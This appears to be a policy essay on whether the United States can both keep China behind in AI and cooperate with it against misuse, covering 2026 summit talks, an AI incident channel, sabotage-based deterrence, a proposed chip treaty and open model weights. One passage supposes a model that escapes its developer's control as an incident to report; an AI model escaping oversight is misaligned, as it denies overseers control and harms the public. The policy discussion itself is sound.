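Better sensors can make an agreement possible, and Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that upheaval inside a country, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can too, by making the country's rivals less sure what to expect. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, states that had relied on informal understandings then protect themselves with a lightly monitored agreement, while states that had expected to be deceived take a calculated risk on one with intensive verification.

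The 1987 missile treaty looks like a case where political upheaval made agreement possible. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, and within three years the Soviet Union had accepted inspections it had long refused. Upheaval can't be enough by itself, since leaders change often and agreements are rare. It may matter most when a workable method of inspection is available or almost ready.

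Chinese researchers are also interested in such methods. In November 2026 Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, on the possibilities and limits of cooperation between the two countries. But the methods could take too long to develop. American negotiators worked out acceptable missile inspections in about two years, while Gorbachev was in power and willing to sign. If the counters and sealed processors take six to eight years to develop and install, a two-year opening would probably close before they were ready, unless work on them had started well before it.

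## What happens when a state pursues both aims at once

The American government already wants China to stay behind in AI and to help keep the most dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, though the two countries may not be able to verify limits on each other's AI for years. Frontier controls target China, but nonproliferation controls need its cooperation, because a supplier that stays out can provide what the others withhold.

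Suppose that in a given year there is a 30 percent chance that criminals get a model able to disable a power grid from an American developer, and an independent 30 percent chance that they get one from a Chinese developer. The chance that they get at least one is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 percent. Perfect American controls would lower it only to 30 percent, and the remaining risk would depend on China. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue on AI and security. One contributor, Kyle Chan, warns of "safety arbitrage", in which criminals use whichever country's models have the weakest safeguards.

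### What the superpowers managed in the 1960s

Gallagher and colleagues noted in 2023 that few people had asked how denying technology to China and Russia would affect those countries' help in stopping the spread of weapons. They did not claim to have the answer. A government can share technology with allies to strengthen them against rivals, or it can organise all the suppliers, perhaps including those rivals, to withhold it from dangerous buyers. Gallagher and colleagues were more confident that trying to do both at once would be "counterproductive".

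China sometimes withholds cooperation in protest. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, it suspended talks with the United States on illegal drugs, among other subjects. In July 2024 it suspended talks on arms control and nonproliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese leaders are evidently willing to link unrelated issues, but both of these suspensions were over Taiwan. They have responded to the chip rules mostly with export controls of their own.

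China also still endorses nonproliferation in principle. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's list of results from Xi's state visit to Washington that September, includes an understanding that Iran should keep its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. In November, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, promised to work against nuclear proliferation, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). Such promises require little, and Putin said that their declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Russia and China have become less willing to enforce the rules against Iran and North Korea, but the war in Ukraine and Iranian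 oil explain that better than chip controls do.

The best evidence that a state can pursue both aims comes from the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty while CoCom, by then almost twenty years old, was still embargoing Soviet trade. Soviet leaders feared a West German bomb, so refusing to help in protest at the embargo would have hurt them too. CoCom's lists covered atomic energy as well as arms and industrial goods, but the Soviet Union already had its own bombs and reactors, so the embargo did not deprive it of anything it needed to enforce the treaty.

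Moscow did demand a concession. The United States had been planning a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, including West Germany, and Soviet negotiators would not accept a treaty that allowed this fleet. Washington let the plan lapse in the mid-1960s. The concession strained relations with Bonn but did not require the United States to relax CoCom or share any technology.

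In AI, the United States and China also seem to have a common interest in keeping dangerous models from criminals. But if China asks for a concession in return for cooperating, it may well ask for chips, which the United States withholds under its frontier controls. The Soviet Union, by contrast, wanted a concession that the embargo did not cover.

A rival may also reject a nonproliferation proposal because it would widen the other side's lead. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that both superpowers give bomb material to an international agency for peaceful use. Gallagher and colleagues point out that equal contributions would have hurt the Soviet Union more, because its stockpile was much smaller. Suppose one country has 1,000 kilograms, the other has 100, and each gives 50. The larger stockpile goes from ten times the size of the smaller one to nineteen times. American officials did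 not expect the Soviet Union to agree. It later joined eleven other countries to negotiate the creation of the IAEA, which opened in 1957 without a stockpile of its own.

### The talks of 2026

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, the model that finds software flaws, was the turning point that restarted official talks between the United States and China. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The two governments have described the results differently.

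| Meeting | China's account | American officials' account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI | A protocol to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | The same, and an agreement to call AI "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November | A call by Xi for AI to stay under human control | An agreement that people must take part in military decisions |

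The evidence for the May protocol is a statement by Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that Bessent announced the protocol in a CNBC interview during the summit and said that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead over China. Reuters also reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Bessent said he knew nothing about the clearances. Five days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed only that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue.

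The September results are the firmest because both governments put them in writing. According to China's list, the two sides will exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House published a matching account. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what counted as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.

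Cold War agreements were much more specific. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised event that might set off a nuclear weapon, and to warn each other before any missile test that would leave their territory in the other's direction. An AI equivalent might cover the theft of a dangerous model, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Chan suggests that such a channel could also help if criminals attacked an American utility and made the attack seem to come from China, because the two governments could quickly compare what they knew.

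The governments' accounts differ on what they agreed to call the technology. The White House said that both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", but the Chinese list calls it AI throughout. China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The disagreement is harmless in itself, but it suggests some caution about other agreements that only one side has reported.

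Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the American rule on rented chips came out. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering "major" military operations. A rule limited to major operations would stop an AI system from launching an invasion, but it might let a drone choose its own targets once the invasion had begun.

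The Chinese account mentions neither version. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent described, but it commits China to much less. In 2024, by contrast, President Biden and Xi both affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

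The new chip rule did not stop the meeting, though analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the rule to test the improvement in relations. The Maryland warning has not come true in its strongest form, since China has kept talking to a government that is tightening controls against it. But China has so far been asked for very little in the talks, and a request that it restrain its own AI companies would test the warning better.

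### Whether the talks depend on an American lead

Bessent said in May that China was interested in discussing safeguards because the United States was ahead, and that he did not think there would be talks if China were leading. If he were right, frontier controls would help nonproliferation, because a longer lead would give China more reason to cooperate.

The record since 2024 does not support this explanation very well. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI and made little progress. The American lead was about as long then as it is now, so it can't explain why the talks have gone further in 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the 2024 failure partly on mismatched delegations, since the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Mythos seems a likelier reason for the progress in 2026, because it gave both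 governments a specific danger to discuss.

China's interest in talks while it was behind in AI is at least consistent with Bessent's claim. At the September summit, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

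If China would refuse to talk when ahead because the country in the lead dislikes limits, the United States has the same reason to refuse now, which is a difficulty for Bessent's argument. A lead may make a country's rival want an agreement while making the country itself less willing to sign one.

China, too, is asking for only some kinds of limits. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that China's foreign ministry rejected American AI companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". A country that is seven months behind has little reason to want a pause that would preserve the gap. That objection does not apply to rules against misuse, which need not preserve it.

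A weaker version of Bessent's claim is easier to defend. The country with the most advanced models usually discovers new dangers first, so it has warnings and testing methods that others want. In a speech ahead of the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release. This advantage helps only if the United States shares some of what it learns. Telling China that the talks depend on its being behind could do harm, because it gives Chinese officials a reason to see the talks as part of the effort to keep China behind.

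### Keeping the talks separate from the controls

MacCarthy and Schonander propose to manage the conflict by separating the two subjects. Technical experts would compare how they test whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and how they reduce those risks. Export controls would stay off the agenda. Neither side would make its precautions depend on the other's, so there would be nothing to bargain over and no promise to verify. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.

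Some people who want much stricter controls also support this separation. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the United States to keep the largest lead it can and says this would not rule out cooperation on safety. But McGuire would also seek agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. MacCarthy and Schonander reject that aim because it would turn the exchange into arms control.

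Parallel action probably gives the talks the best chance of lasting, but it limits what they can achieve. It works where each country would take a precaution anyway and only needs to know how. It does not help with precautions that a government avoids because they would put its own companies at a disadvantage.

Even exchanging testing methods carries some risk. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he would be wary of a dialogue because it would probably lead to theft of intellectual property. A test of whether a model can help design a pathogen may also show someone how to make the model better at it. Experts can share the general method and withhold the dangerous questions, but their counterparts then have to take more on trust.

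The two aims are harder to separate when deciding who gets access to Mythos. Anthropic's programme for using the model to find and repair flaws grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and the company refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Letting Chinese banks use the model to repair their systems would serve nonproliferation but put the American lead at risk. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave access out of the talks because granting it is politically impossible in Washington.

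On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. The order affected allies as much as China, as a nonproliferation control would. It also left Americans with sole use of the stronger model, so an official who cared only about the American lead could have supported it too.

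### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang try to combine both aims in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was head of the data company Scale AI at the time. Under their strategy, the United States would deter any bid for dominance through superintelligence, keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, and compete with China by making more of its own chips, buying drones and attracting foreign scientists.

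The deterrent is the threat of sabotage. If one country seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could spy on the project, corrupt the training run, attack the data centre's power supply or, as a last resort, bomb it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that this deterrent already exists, because no major power would let another take control of its future.

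If the strategy is right, deterrence could reduce the conflict between the two aims. China could tolerate an American lead more easily if it could stop the United States from turning that lead into dominance. It would then have less to lose by helping with nonproliferation, just as the Soviet Union could help once it had a secure nuclear force. The strategy compares chips to the material for nuclear bombs and proposes that governments track the chips.

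The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weak in one important respect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage has to come before the harm, while the target is still training a model. The saboteur must judge whether that training run would bring dominance. The two governments could easily disagree, and the target might think it was only building a better product.

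Sabotage may also gain little time. Around 2009 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran replaced them within about a year. An AI developer can restore a damaged model from a backup much faster. Bombing the developer's data centre would cause a longer delay, but it would be an act of war against a nuclear power.

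Defenders can reply that a short delay matters if the race is short, and that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a strategy about it. In that case it is better to agree in advance on what would provoke sabotage, and to build large data centres far from cities. This is a fair argument for managing a danger that exists anyway, but a weaker one for relying on that danger to keep the peace.

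The strategy's worst internal problem is that deterrence and nonproliferation encourage opposite behaviour. Tracking chips requires countries to be open about their data centres, but the threat of sabotage gives countries a reason to hide them.

### A treaty on chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a reward instead of a threat. Under the proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if it regulated its largest AI projects and an international agency certified the rules. The rules would require developers to assess the risks before training a model, protect it from theft and submit it to independent tests before release.

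Belfield would build the agreement in stages on the existing export controls. Every advanced chip would first get an identity number and an entry in a register. Auditors would then track chips from owner to owner and check a random sample. Later, features built into the chips would help show that owners were following the rules.

Chips suit this approach because so few companies can make them. Belfield reports that each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Offering this reward resembles American policy in the 1950s. A 1955 National Security Council directive recommended helping other countries build reactors because this would give the United States knowledge of their nuclear activities and influence over them.

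The treaty would change the purpose of the chip controls. Today an American official can refuse a sale because the buyer is Chinese. Under the treaty, the official would ask whether the buyer's country followed the rules, and a country could earn access by changing its conduct. By the tests for classifying controls, that would bring a frontier control much closer to a nonproliferation control.

But it is unclear whether the United States would then sell its best chips to a China that followed every rule. Selling them would give up one of its main ways of staying ahead, while refusing would make the treaty a frontier control with inspectors and leave China no reason to join. Belfield also proposes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train the most advanced models, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the project's last phase. Chinese officials might reasonably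 conclude that they were expected to accept the rules now but wait to share the benefits.

The reward also cannot influence countries that do not need to import chips. No one could punish the United States, for example, by refusing to sell it Nvidia's products. American chips become less valuable to China as its own improve, so the time for making such an offer is limited. The reversals over the H20 would make China slower to accept years of inspections in return for promised sales.

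Belfield acknowledges that the proposal also assumes the best models will keep needing ever more computing power, so that only a handful of companies can build them. If that stops being true, controlling chips becomes much less useful, and so does Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan to track them.

Both designs conflict with a policy of keeping the largest possible lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* requires the United States to accept that China could wreck the most advanced American projects, and Belfield's treaty requires it to sell China good chips in return for compliance. The United States could accept either condition more easily if it wanted only a lead of a fixed size.

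### Open model weights

A company that releases a model's weights lets anyone download the model, change it and run it without the company's knowledge. Users can remove the safeguards, and the company can't take the model back. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June because customers were using it on computers the company controlled. It could not have withdrawn weights that were already on thousands of other people's machines.

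Governments still have good reasons to like open models. Foreign companies and public services that build on a country's models come to depend on its technology and technical standards. Almost all Chinese models are open, which MacCarthy and Schonander explain partly as a way to establish them in other countries' infrastructure. The Trump administration likewise said in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that open models had "geostrategic value".

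An American developer that published its best model would gain influence abroad, but it would give Chinese developers the model its computing power had produced. A Chinese developer gives away less by publishing, since American companies already have better models. The country that is behind therefore has more reason to publish. As a result, the spread of dangerous capabilities depends heavily on Chinese companies, which the United States does not regulate.

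Frontier controls can help nonproliferation here. Open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months. If a closed American model can find and exploit a certain kind of software flaw in April, defenders have until sometime between August and November to fix such flaws before anyone can download a model that does the same. A control that delayed Chinese developers by two months would give defenders two more months to make repairs. Chinese organisations that cannot use the American model would benefit least, because they might not learn of their flaws in that time.

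The same controls may also encourage open releases. A Chinese company that lacks the chips to run its model for millions of foreign customers can publish the weights and let the customers supply the computing power. Chinese developers had other motives for openness, so it is hard to say how much the controls added. But stricter chip limits could plausibly make closed models less attractive to them.

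Bessent said before the September summit that he expected the talks to cover both open and closed models. MacCarthy and Schonander think experts should discuss how to make open models safer, which is an unsolved technical problem. They warn against pressing China to stop publishing them, because Chinese officials would see this as a way to weaken Chinese companies using safety as a pretext. The demand would also conflict with American policy, which encourages American developers to publish.

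A narrower rule might apply only to dangerous capabilities. Both countries would test a model before releasing its weights, since testing afterwards would be too late, and withhold it if, for example, it could help a novice make a biological weapon. China's commerce ministry seems to accept some of this reasoning, as it has said it is worried about malicious code, but its draft export controls are lenient towards open releases.

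Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors to the Brookings collection, supports joint action on particular high-risk uses but opposes broad limits on the spread of AI, which could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. A rule that let developers publish everything below a tested danger level would partly meet that objection. It would still burden China more than the United States at first, because the best American models are already closed. China could fairly ask for something in return, most obviously the chips it lacks.
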